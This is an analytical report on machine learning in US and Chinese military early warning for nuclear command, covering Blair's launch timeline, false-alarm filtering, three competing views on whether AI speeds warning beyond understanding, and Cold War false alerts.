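# AI in Military Early Warning and the Gap Between Warning and Understanding

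## How a warning travels from sensor to leader, and where AI enters

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a possible attack and report it to a country's leaders. The United States built its first one in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, then had to rework it quickly after the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and put Sputnik into orbit in 1957. Early warning is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warnings, confer, and give orders about nuclear weapons.

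Computers have done part of the sorting from the start. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the air-defence network that processed radar data by computer in the 1950s, the missile-warning radars that filtered clutter from their own returns, and the 1970s satellites whose software distinguished a missile's exhaust plume from background heat. Armed forces are now adding machine learning, which is software that derives its sorting rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. It can process more data than a crew can, and faster.

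A leader deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons has to understand a warning as well as receive it, so faster warning may not be what the leader lacks. Understanding a warning means being able to say what is happening, why, how sure one is, and what evidence would show the judgement wrong. The dispute over AI in early warning is about whether warnings can now reach leaders faster than leaders can understand them, and whether that gap makes a mistaken war more likely. To judge the dispute, one has to know how the minutes between detection and decision are spent.

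### Two kinds of warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, usually because sensors have detected a missile launch. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may be preparing to attack. It comes from observing activity such as mobile missiles leaving their bases or bombers dispersing.

A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, describes US practice in detail. STRATCOM released it in 2018 under freedom-of-information law. Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* for the Nautilus Institute, the research group that had requested it, and cautions that newer orders may have replaced it. (Peter Hayes of Nautilus and Peter Hays of the Federation of American Scientists study are different people.) STRATCOM defines strategic warning as warning that comes minutes, hours, days or longer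 before hostilities begin, probably from intelligence. But the instruction also uses "strategic" missile warning to mean the detection of missiles already on their way to North America. This report calls that tactical warning, and Hayes objects that the document conflates the two.

In practice, strategic and tactical warning affect each other. During the Cold War, American commanders and intelligence agencies looked for signs that Soviet leaders were preparing their forces for a surprise attack (National Security Archive, 2019). Such signs influence how people read a later launch report, and they can also give leaders more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre working for the US government, argued that spotting the key indicators early would let planners prepare options before any missile was launched, leaving more time for discussion once tactical warning came. The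 same study identified an attack on the national leadership as the case that leaves the least time.

Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how much warning is possible. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional missiles, hypersonic weapons or missiles fired from submarines.

### One launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out the warning chain for a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he studied nuclear command, and his timeline is one expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule. The table condenses his timeline.

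| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume and transmit the data | Sensors and computers |
| 4 | Crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Pentagon command centre or STRATCOM |
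| 9–10 | Briefing on the threat and the response options | STRATCOM commander |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack | Radar and warning crews |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | President |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits it | President, then the Pentagon command centre |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and ICBMs leave their silos | Launch crews |
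| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | |

US infrared satellites, chiefly those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), detect a missile's exhaust during the four to seven minutes in which its engines burn. At that point the crew knows that something very hot is rising from a particular place, but not that it is a missile. A real launch has to stand out from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites, which STRATCOM lists as background noise. The sensors also pick up jet afterburners. The decision to release a notification can be automated or made by an operator. STRATCOM acknowledges that a sensor able to detect launches will also produce some anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance between the two, but they cannot eliminate anomalous reports.

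Computers track the hot spot across successive images to work out the missile's heading. When two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the computers can also fix its position in three dimensions. The missile can still change speed and direction while its engines burn, so the predicted landing area starts as a wide fan and narrows later. Early on, the crew knows the launch point well but has only a rough idea of the target.

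STRATCOM calls characterisation "discrimination". Software and analysts use location, heading and similar features to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that do not. STRATCOM says the notification sent to command centres should supply the who, what, when and where that commanders need for a decision, but does not include "why" in that list.

A crew then has to make an assessment and stand behind it. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for aerospace warning, assesses attacks on North America. Regional US commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and STRATCOM takes over if the responsible command cannot do the job. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how NORAD's Command Director contacts sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opens a conference line, and then tells everyone on the line whether the launch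 threatens North America. Much of this work is checking the equipment, which people can do in a few minutes. They cannot determine the purpose of the launch that quickly, so at minute four the crews give a level of confidence without knowing it.

How much proof a crew needs depends on where the missile is going. For forces within reach of short-range missiles, US commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. To prevent accidental reports, crews normally have to take two separate actions to release one, but in a crisis or a war the site commander may reduce that to one action. For an attack on North America, certainty comes first, and STRATCOM repeatedly insists on "unambiguous" information. Hayes finds that word misleading, since real information usually arrives degraded. He also notes that the same satellites and ground stations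 serve both kinds of warning, so a fault in one of them can affect both.

The conference of commanders has three grades: a routine Missile Display Conference, a Threat Assessment Conference, and a Missile Attack Conference. Few launches get past the lowest grade. A duty record held by the National Security Archive describes one that did. On a 14 March during the Cold War, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual, but the possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon command centre opened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 and closed it five minutes later, after they had placed both impact points in Kamchatka. People used later data to correct an early estimate, as the procedure intends, but forces had already acted on that estimate. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers,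 changed its readiness at 21:30, and the president's emergency command aircraft began rolling at 21:32, as the conference opened.

If the alarm reaches the last stage, the leader gets a briefing. In Blair's reconstruction, the STRATCOM commander has about a minute to describe the threat, go through the response options and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend one. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior figures sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president alone decides. By then the president knows that missiles are flying and roughly where they are heading. Nobody on the call can tell from sensor data whether the Russian leadership ordered the launch, whether the warheads are nuclear, or whether this is the whole attack.

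### The second sensor and the deadline

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites measure heat, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile, so a fault or trick of the light that causes a false detection in one is unlikely to cause a matching one in the other. Two infrared satellites viewing the same plume help fix its position, but they do not satisfy the rule because the same glare could mislead both. According to Hays, the Pentagon issued guidance on two independent sources after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. He adds that the term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified government documents, but STRATCOM's 2011 instruction uses it.

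On Blair's timeline, dual phenomenology can protect the president's final decision, but it comes too late to stop a false alarm from reaching the president. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the attack and the response options nine to ten minutes after launch, based on infrared data alone. Ground radars detect the missiles ten to 15 minutes after launch, so their confirmation arrives while the president is already deliberating. Hays similarly allows that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake a president.

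Radar coverage also has gaps. STRATCOM rates a sensor system green when it covers 75 per cent or more of the threat area, so only one kind of sensor may detect some launches. The United States has shut down its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and analysts cited by Hays see an exploitable gap to the south. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that could approach from that direction. Cruise missiles are even harder to detect, and Blair expects stealthy ones fired from submarines off the US coast to go undetected for their whole flight. That would be a missed warning, meaning a real attack that goes unreported or is reported but not believed.

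These gaps would matter less if leaders could wait. They might not be able to under launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands. The National Security Archive traces the idea to early US war plans, which marked Soviet and later Chinese command centres, air defences, missile sites and air bases as "time urgent" targets. Hitting them as soon as warning information came in became a lasting priority. Another motive for launching on warning is that missiles in silos cannot be moved out of the way.

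Blair's timeline implies that the president has to decide by about minute 17, about seven minutes after the briefing. Before the first detonations, the Pentagon needs about two minutes to format and send the order, the launch crews about two to authenticate it, and the ICBMs about five to fly out. The submarines do not impose this deadline, because they begin firing at 35 to 40 minutes, after the Russian warheads have started to land.

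Outsiders cannot tell how binding the seven minutes are, because the United States deliberately keeps its intentions vague to leave an attacker unsure. Hays describes three options: launching after confirming a large attack, launching after the first detonations, or riding out the whole strike before responding. He writes that operational plans contain elements of all three.

### What machine learning does now, and what the Pentagon is asking for

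The publicly known AI programmes cluster at the front of this chain, in detection, tracking and characterisation.

The clearest case of machine learning in service is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground system that processes data from US missile-warning satellites. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the Space Force accepted the system's second operational delivery on 23 September 2025, for the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base. Matt McHugh of SciTec, the contractor, said the company was delivering AI and machine learning "throughout the stack", along with better image processing and signal detection. He said the combination had dramatically increased sensitivity, so that crews could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. McHugh was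 describing his own company's product and gave no figures. If he is right about the sensitivity, STRATCOM's trade-off applies, because a more sensitive detector produces more anomalous reports unless a later step removes them.

Warning systems already produce a lot of clutter to remove. A team at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, noted that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, and proposed machine learning as the remedy. Taken at face value, those numbers imply about five real launches a month. But Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts must measure different things. The Space Force's "false alarms" are most likely tracks that computers open and someone discards well before a commander hears of them. The ratio therefore does not mean that crews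 send up 1,200 false attack warnings for each true one.

Northrop Grumman developed software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning to filter out false tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a likely missile or not. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, puts the reduction in false tracks at 80 per cent. On the Space Force's ratio, that would leave about 240 false tracks for each real launch. A filter can also fail by deleting the track of a real missile. The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often that happens, which matters at least as much for nuclear warning. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported in January 2024 that Northrop was aiming to deliver the software in early 2025. That plan is weaker evidence of use than the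 formal acceptance FORGE received.

The Maven Smart System is a tool for sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors and reports into one picture. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance and intelligence data. According to Hays, the aim was to detect objects faster and make the targeting that follows more efficient. Such a system is more relevant to strategic warning than to the minutes after a launch, because it helps analysts follow what an adversary's forces are doing on the ground. The difficulty in strategic warning is inferring intentions from those movements, and better object detection does not do that by itself.

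In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to propose a more ambitious fusion system, with replies due on the 24th. The system so far exists only as this request. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Information must reach the operator's display within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two. Each alert must carry a confidence score, and companies must provide transparent reasoning and data provenance, a record of the sources behind each output. The alerts must work under any of three arrangements: with an analyst in the loop, with a person supervising who can step in, or in an automated workflow, where the output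 goes straight to another machine.

The five seconds seem less important when compared with Blair's timeline, in which about three minutes pass between the first detection and the crew's statement of confidence. People spend part of that time talking to one another. A faster display could give the crew slightly longer to think. It could equally lead their superiors to expect an answer sooner, and a limit on latency does not determine which will happen.

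The confidence score may matter more, because it would arrive when the crew now has to state its own confidence. The score covers one part of understanding, how sure to be, but only if somebody has tested it against real cases. The reasoning and provenance cover more, because an analyst who can look up which sensors support an alert can also work out what would undermine it. The Defense Innovation Unit also wants the software to go beyond what happened and where, by attributing events to particular actors and bringing out "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss, which comes close to asking it to explain why something is happening. Agahi doubts that AI is suited to this. She argues that software may be good at detecting launches but may lack the knowledge of political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

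The option of automated workflows makes most sense for missile defence. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects the call with the shortage of interceptors such as the Patriot, which means operators must decide quickly where to use them. The call does not mention nuclear command. But battlefield and nuclear warning already share satellites and ground stations, and a fused picture built for one could well inform the other. Hays describes how the rules lag behind. SBIRS has passed a formal certification for nuclear command, meant to keep ambiguity and error out of the chain. The Pentagon is now fielding larger, mixed networks of sensors that may contribute to nuclear warning without having passed it, and nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry.

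Further up the chain, the uses of AI are still mostly proposals. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. For the conference and the briefing, he and others have in mind a decision-support system, meaning software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. It might simulate how an adversary would react to a given move. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. Because the promise includes "informing" the decision, it also covers the warning data, and an automated workflow that fed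 the nuclear chain would be hard to reconcile with it.

### China's posture, as outsiders infer it

China has been acquiring the hardware for launch on warning. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, it has infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars, which together could detect incoming ICBMs and allow a counterstrike before the first warheads explode. How China would check an alarm is much less clear. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably does not require both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack (dual phenomenology), although it has both.

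Outside observers infer this from openly published Chinese writing. An authoritative 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A research director in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors were mainly concerned with missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Chinese researchers who do study false alarms tend to propose engineering fixes, and several teams with military ties have worked on models that combine readings from different sensors into a single assessment.

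Merging sensor data reduces the effect of any one sensor's errors and still works if one sensor fails. But dual phenomenology depends on tracing each detection back to its own sensor and checking that two sensors agree independently. Richter and Tom fear that operators given one high-confidence answer and a few minutes to decide would accept it. They suggest that AI and data fusion "could be" China's preferred way of reducing false alarms, but they don't show that China relies on AI to tell real attacks from false ones. They also say that high confidence on any of this is difficult to reach.

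The silence of Chinese journals on procedural safeguards is weak evidence that there are none. Engineers publish about algorithms, but any nuclear state would keep secret a rule on who must confirm an attack before the leadership may fire. STRATCOM's own instruction came out only because a research institute asked for it. Some evidence also suggests the opposite. In 2021, a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, the second of them Soviet, to argue against automating retaliation. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden both affirmed that humans should stay in the loop on nuclear decisions.

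Richter and Tom list three things that would suggest a real safeguard: evidence that fused outputs are only advisory, more discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders, or separate algorithms for each type of sensor. Separate algorithms would be the strongest sign, because Chinese operators could then compare two answers. The provenance record that the Defense Innovation Unit is asking for could serve the same purpose for American crews, if they have time to read it.

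## Three views of whether warning is outrunning understanding

Analysts disagree about whether warning is outrunning understanding, including whether crews and leaders have time to check a machine's output. Some think AI speeds up warning more than it can speed up interpretation, so leaders will act on warnings they do not yet understand (the speed view). Others expect better machine warning to remove errors and leave leaders more time (the accuracy view). Writers who studied surprise attacks long before armies had machine learning attribute the gap to people and institutions (the institutional view). Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and most who expect AI to improve early warning also list ways it could go wrong.

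### The speed view

Dennis Phua states the speed view most clearly in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. His example is Joint Sword-2024A, the exercises China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, took office. Taiwan reported significant Chinese air and naval activity, and governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. They could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, coercing Taiwan, deterring others or preparing for a conflict, because the same movements fitted all four explanations. Better sensors would have shown the ships in more detail without ruling out any of these explanations.

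Phua bases his argument on the difference between seeing and explaining. Software can classify patterns, flag anomalies and generate response options in seconds. Leaders still have to judge the adversary's intentions, weigh competing explanations, coordinate with allies and anticipate how others will see their actions. Phua allows that AI may help with this work, but it is harder to speed up, in part because some of it consists of talks between governments.

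He then argues that precaution requires less confidence than interpretation. A leader can raise readiness, order more surveillance, consult allies or make a public statement without knowing that an attack is coming, as long as doing nothing looks riskier. A leader who receives an earlier warning can therefore act on it before the interpretation is finished.

But the adversary can see many of these precautions. It may read a deployment as preparation to escalate, extra surveillance as the selection of targets, and talks among allies as a coalition forming against it. If it takes precautions in turn, the leaders who moved first have to interpret a situation they have changed, and they may respond to reactions that their own measures caused. Most warnings about military AI concern machines that malfunction or have too much authority, but the sequence Phua describes can happen when every sensor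 works, no machine has too much authority, and everyone behaves sensibly.

An invented example shows how much the adversary's reaction matters. Suppose a precaution does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 200 units if an attack were coming. A leader who compares only those two figures should take the precaution whenever the chance of attack is above 0.5 per cent. Now suppose the adversary's reaction to the precaution adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that would do 1,000 units of harm. The precaution's expected harm rises from 1 unit to 11, and the leader should hold off until the chance of attack reaches 5.5 per cent. A leader who overlooks the reaction will act at one-eleventh of the probability that would justify acting. Faster detection brings that leader to the 0.5 per cent mark sooner, but it does not help estimate the adversary's reaction, which matters most here.

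Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security policy, are more concerned with what happens in the leader's mind. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's systems could bring about a nuclear war through the people who use them, by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. They are responding to the fear that a future AI could escape human control and start a nuclear war by itself. Information overload differs from the problem Phua describes, in which leaders know too little about what a movement means, because an overloaded leader may already have the answer among the reports but no time to find it.

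Slovic and Lin wrote about these blind spots in an earlier book chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*. They argued that fast, intuitive thinking is badly suited to nuclear decisions, partly because feeling does not grow with the number of victims. They quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man and yet talked impersonally about a hundred million dead. A president given the one-minute briefing that Blair describes could judge the expected death toll by little more than intuition.

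Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who used to run Project Maven, worries most about false confidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for Arms Control Today, Shanahan (2025) describes how it could build up. A flawed or manipulated model makes an error, the next system takes that error as its input, and the mistake spreads. People under extreme stress are then prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. The hardest case is AI used outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) for a conventional assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning without being labeled as AI-assisted. The leader who relies on it may not know that AI was involved, and so may be unable to judge how far to trust it. Shanahan thinks there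 may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a 2025 meeting of Pugwash, a long-running forum of scientists on nuclear dangers, Lin (2025) doubts that a leader could simply ask the software for its reasons. An engineer writes out a conventional program's instructions, he points out, but people have to infer a machine-learning system's reasoning after the fact. He adds that machine learning is fundamentally statistical and that some questions need a causal explanation. Why an adversary is moving its missiles is one such question. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine an official who is told that a launch is 94 per cent probable by a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official can accept or reject the number but can't question the reasoning behind it.

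The main objection is that waiting can also be fatal, because a government that holds back visible precautions until it understands the situation may find its forces unready when the attack comes. Phua agrees that delay may carry unacceptable risks in some crises, and says he does not want slower warning systems. He proposes sorting responses by how visible and reversible they are, so that leaders can take the quiet ones at once. That answers the objection only when the quiet responses are enough, and mobilising an army is visible and hard to reverse.

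His evidence is also weaker than his reasoning. The exercises around Taiwan ended after two days without the spiral he describes, and he says himself that this was not an AI crisis. The case shows that a warning can arrive without an explanation, and that governments lived with this for two days. None of these writers has measured the time available for judgement and found it shrinking. Nazir and Imtiaz assert that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems designed to shorten it, while Shanahan wrote nine months earlier that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. Both claims are too strong. The Space Force accepted FORGE, an American ground system, in the same month that Shanahan's article appeared, which counts against his claim, but one system in one country does not support a claim about all nine.

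### The accuracy view

People who expect AI to make early warning safer point to the mistakes that crews and sensors already make. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because it can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than a person can. She reasons that short decision times and high stress make a nuclear crisis so dangerous, so anything that gives leaders more time could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a blog post by a policy intern at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, Higgins (2025) applies the same reasoning to the United States, and thinks that faster and more accurate information would help the president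 assess a threat and would make close calls rarer.

Despite his worries, Shanahan reports that many scholars who fear AI in nuclear command also see ways it could steady relations between nuclear powers. He lists early warning first, followed by more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces and better tools for checking that countries keep to arms control agreements. Accurate warning might calm a crisis, because a leader who trusts the system to catch a real launch has less reason to act early on an ambiguous troop movement.

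How much time AI could save depends on the kind of warning. In tactical warning, a missile's flight time is fixed, so AI can save at most the few minutes crews now spend sorting and checking data. In strategic warning, software that detected an adversary's preparations early could gain days. But Phua's difficulty is also greatest there, because the same preparations can be consistent with several intentions.

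Messmer herself raises the best-known objection, which is that machine learning needs large amounts of training data and very little exists on nuclear crises. A system trained on other crises might miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one, because those signals would depend on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. Higgins adds that such a system could reach false conclusions that look accurate.

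The objection is strong for some tasks and weak for others. American crews watch real missile launches every month, so engineers have plenty of examples for training and testing software to recognize a missile's exhaust, and can have some confidence in the result. They have almost nothing with which to train or test software to judge whether a launch is an attack, because no launch has ever begun a nuclear war. Even recognizing missiles becomes harder in wartime, when an adversary might launch many at once while jamming or blinding the sensors. Tests on peacetime launches would not show how well the software works under those conditions.

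Shanahan's objection applies even when the data is good and the software works. Countries hide some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. An AI system that reliably finds those launchers gives its owner excellent strategic warning, but also a list of targets. The country on the other side would see that it was losing its ability to retaliate and would have more reason to strike early in a crisis. Advocates can reply that the same surveillance lets countries verify arms control agreements, as both Messmer and Shanahan note, and so builds trust. This helps where an agreement exists, but without one the observed country has no way of knowing that the observer only wants warning. Shanahan also thinks that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. If so, buying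 a warning system would be another visible precaution of the kind Phua describes.

The advocates also disagree about what the saved time is for. Higgins wants AI to support the decision process without necessarily speeding it up, and he warns that countries may rush to automate instead. General Cotton wanted AI to speed decisions up. A president who wants longer to think needs the preparation to go faster but the decision itself to stay slow. The two aims are compatible if someone writes procedures that reserve the saved minutes for deliberation. Otherwise, whoever pushes hardest will probably decide how the time is used, and in a crisis that is unlikely to be the person who wants to wait.

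### The institutional view

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, described the gap between warning and understanding in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables for months before the attack of 7 December 1941, and she wanted to know why it still came as a surprise. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is a clue that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of other clues that are irrelevant or point somewhere else. She concluded that the United States had plenty of signals but could not pick them out from the noise, and that the difference became obvious only in hindsight.

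Much of what she calls noise was true. Japan was preparing to attack in Southeast Asia. Analysts had grounds to expect a Japanese move against the Soviet Union, and commanders in Hawaii had grounds to fear sabotage. On 27 November, the Navy Department sent the Pacific Fleet a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as the likely targets. General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, received a separate warning from Washington. He prepared for saboteurs and bunched his aircraft together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easy targets from the air.

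Even tactical warning failed. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu detected a large formation of aircraft, about fifty minutes before the bombs fell. The radar and the telephone both worked, but the officer who took their call knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry.

Sensor fusion would have helped with part of this. The decoded cables were so secret that only a few officials saw them, usually one at a time and without keeping copies, so hardly anyone could compare them. Software could have compared them, but it would then have faced the same competing explanations as the analysts did, with most of the evidence pointing to Southeast Asia. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, denied in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that the signals were there. He argued that no intercepted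 message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor and that the failure came from collecting too little intelligence. If Kahn is right, Pearl Harbor supports the accuracy view better than Wohlstetter's, since better sensors can make up for a shortage of evidence.

The political scientist Richard Betts generalized Wohlstetter's observation in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He found that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the analysis most often made the decisive mistake, and the people who gathered the information seldom did. The evidence is ambiguous, leaders are busy, and they read new reports in the light of policies they have already committed to. Betts thought reform could improve matters only at the margin, because each remedy creates a new problem. If an agency appoints someone to argue the unpopular case, colleagues learn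 to treat the exercise as a ritual. If it assumes the worst every time, it wastes money and may provoke the adversary. If it makes its warning system more sensitive, people hear more false alarms and stop listening.

Something very similar happened to Israel in 1973. In the spring, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel took costly steps to ready its forces. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely, and no attack came. In the autumn, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again. Zeira's analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt, a theory Israelis later called "the Concept". They took the Egyptian movements for an exercise, as Egypt claimed. On 5 October Zeira still rated the chance of war as low. That night an Egyptian source told the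 head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel got roughly ten hours' notice, but its plans assumed about two days to mobilise the reserves.

The Syrian case fits the speed view poorly. In mid-September Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in an air battle, and Israeli analysts explained the Syrian build-up partly as a reaction. They had asked the question Phua wants leaders to ask, whether the other side was merely responding to their own actions, and reached the wrong answer. Speed also mattered. If Israel had believed a warning a day and a half earlier, it would have had far more troops at the front. The obstacle was disbelief, since the troop movements had been visible for days.

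On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war began, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza across a border lined with cameras, sensors and remotely controlled guns. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman, New York Times, 2023) reported that Israeli officials had obtained the plan, a document of about 40 pages that Hamas later followed closely. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. On the night before the attack, Israeli officers learned that dozens of phones in Gaza were switching to Israeli SIM cards. They conferred and judged an exercise more likely than an assault.

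Faster processing would probably have added little. The officials had the plan for over a year and the final signs for hours. Software might have spotted the match between the exercise and the plan, but the analyst had already done so. It would have helped only if the colonel, who did not believe his colleague, had believed the software. He might have, which is one reason people's trust in machines matters so much to this dispute.

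All three cases are missed warnings, though, while the fear about AI is mostly about false alarms that leaders believe. In 1941, 1973 and 2023, people explained away real preparations because they didn't expect an attack. The same habit could protect them from a false alarm in quiet times but make one far more dangerous in a crisis, when everybody expects an attack. The cases also played out over days or months, so they support the institutional view for strategic warning but are much weaker evidence about a leader who has seven minutes to decide. They also don't show how often warnings fail, because historians write fewer books about warnings that worked.

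The institutional view has current defenders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places the danger with people rather than AI. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* makes a related case about leaders. Deterrence has always assumed that they are rational, which the article calls dubious at best, and personalist and autocratic leaders were a heightened risk before AI. But the same article counts AI among the things that add to misperception and time pressure, and the usual reply to the institutional view is that AI can make an old weakness worse in this way. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a new technology upsets policymakers' expectations and their organisations' routines in the middle of a crisis, when they are least able to adjust. Phua also presents AI as a new pressure on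 an old kind of instability, so he and Betts are closer than they first appear. They differ over where to intervene, because on Betts's account a government that restrained its software without changing its habits of mind would still be surprised.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions on which there is evidence.

- What stopped past false alarms? If a second sensor exposed them, better sensors and software should expose more. If an officer's doubt did, or a few spare minutes, then faster and more confident systems could remove the protection.
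- How far can anyone believe a warning of something that almost never happens? Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector may produce mainly false alarms, and the accuracy view needs an answer to that.
- Can software judge intentions? Phua and Lin give reasons for doubt. The analysts of 1941, 1973 and 2023 judged them badly too, so the fair comparison is with real analysts under pressure.
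- Do people trust machines by the right amount? Shanahan fears automation bias. The colonel of 2023 suggests the opposite danger, and if officers treat software as he treated his colleague they will show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more readily than its accuracy warrants.
- Does AI buy time, or help people interpret what they see? Messmer and Higgins hope that leaders will get the minutes that machines save. Phua expects pressure to act to arrive sooner as well, in which case the extra minutes would help only if leaders had some way of using them to find out what the warning meant.

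## False missile warnings from 1960 to 1995 and what stopped them

American crews sorted false signs of attack from real ones every day during the Cold War, and very few of the false ones reached anyone senior. After two alarms in one week of June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) records 3,703 routine missile display conferences, the lowest grade, in the 18 months to June 1980, with 1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers held another 147, nearly two a week, because a detection might have threatened North America (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980). Four alarms reached the next grade, the threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the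 grade that brings in the president.

The first of the four conferences was on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The other three followed the test data of November 1979, the Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands in March 1980 and the failed chip of June 1980. Under White House notification rules held by the National Security Archive, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have immediately turned any of these into a missile attack conference, with a call to the president.

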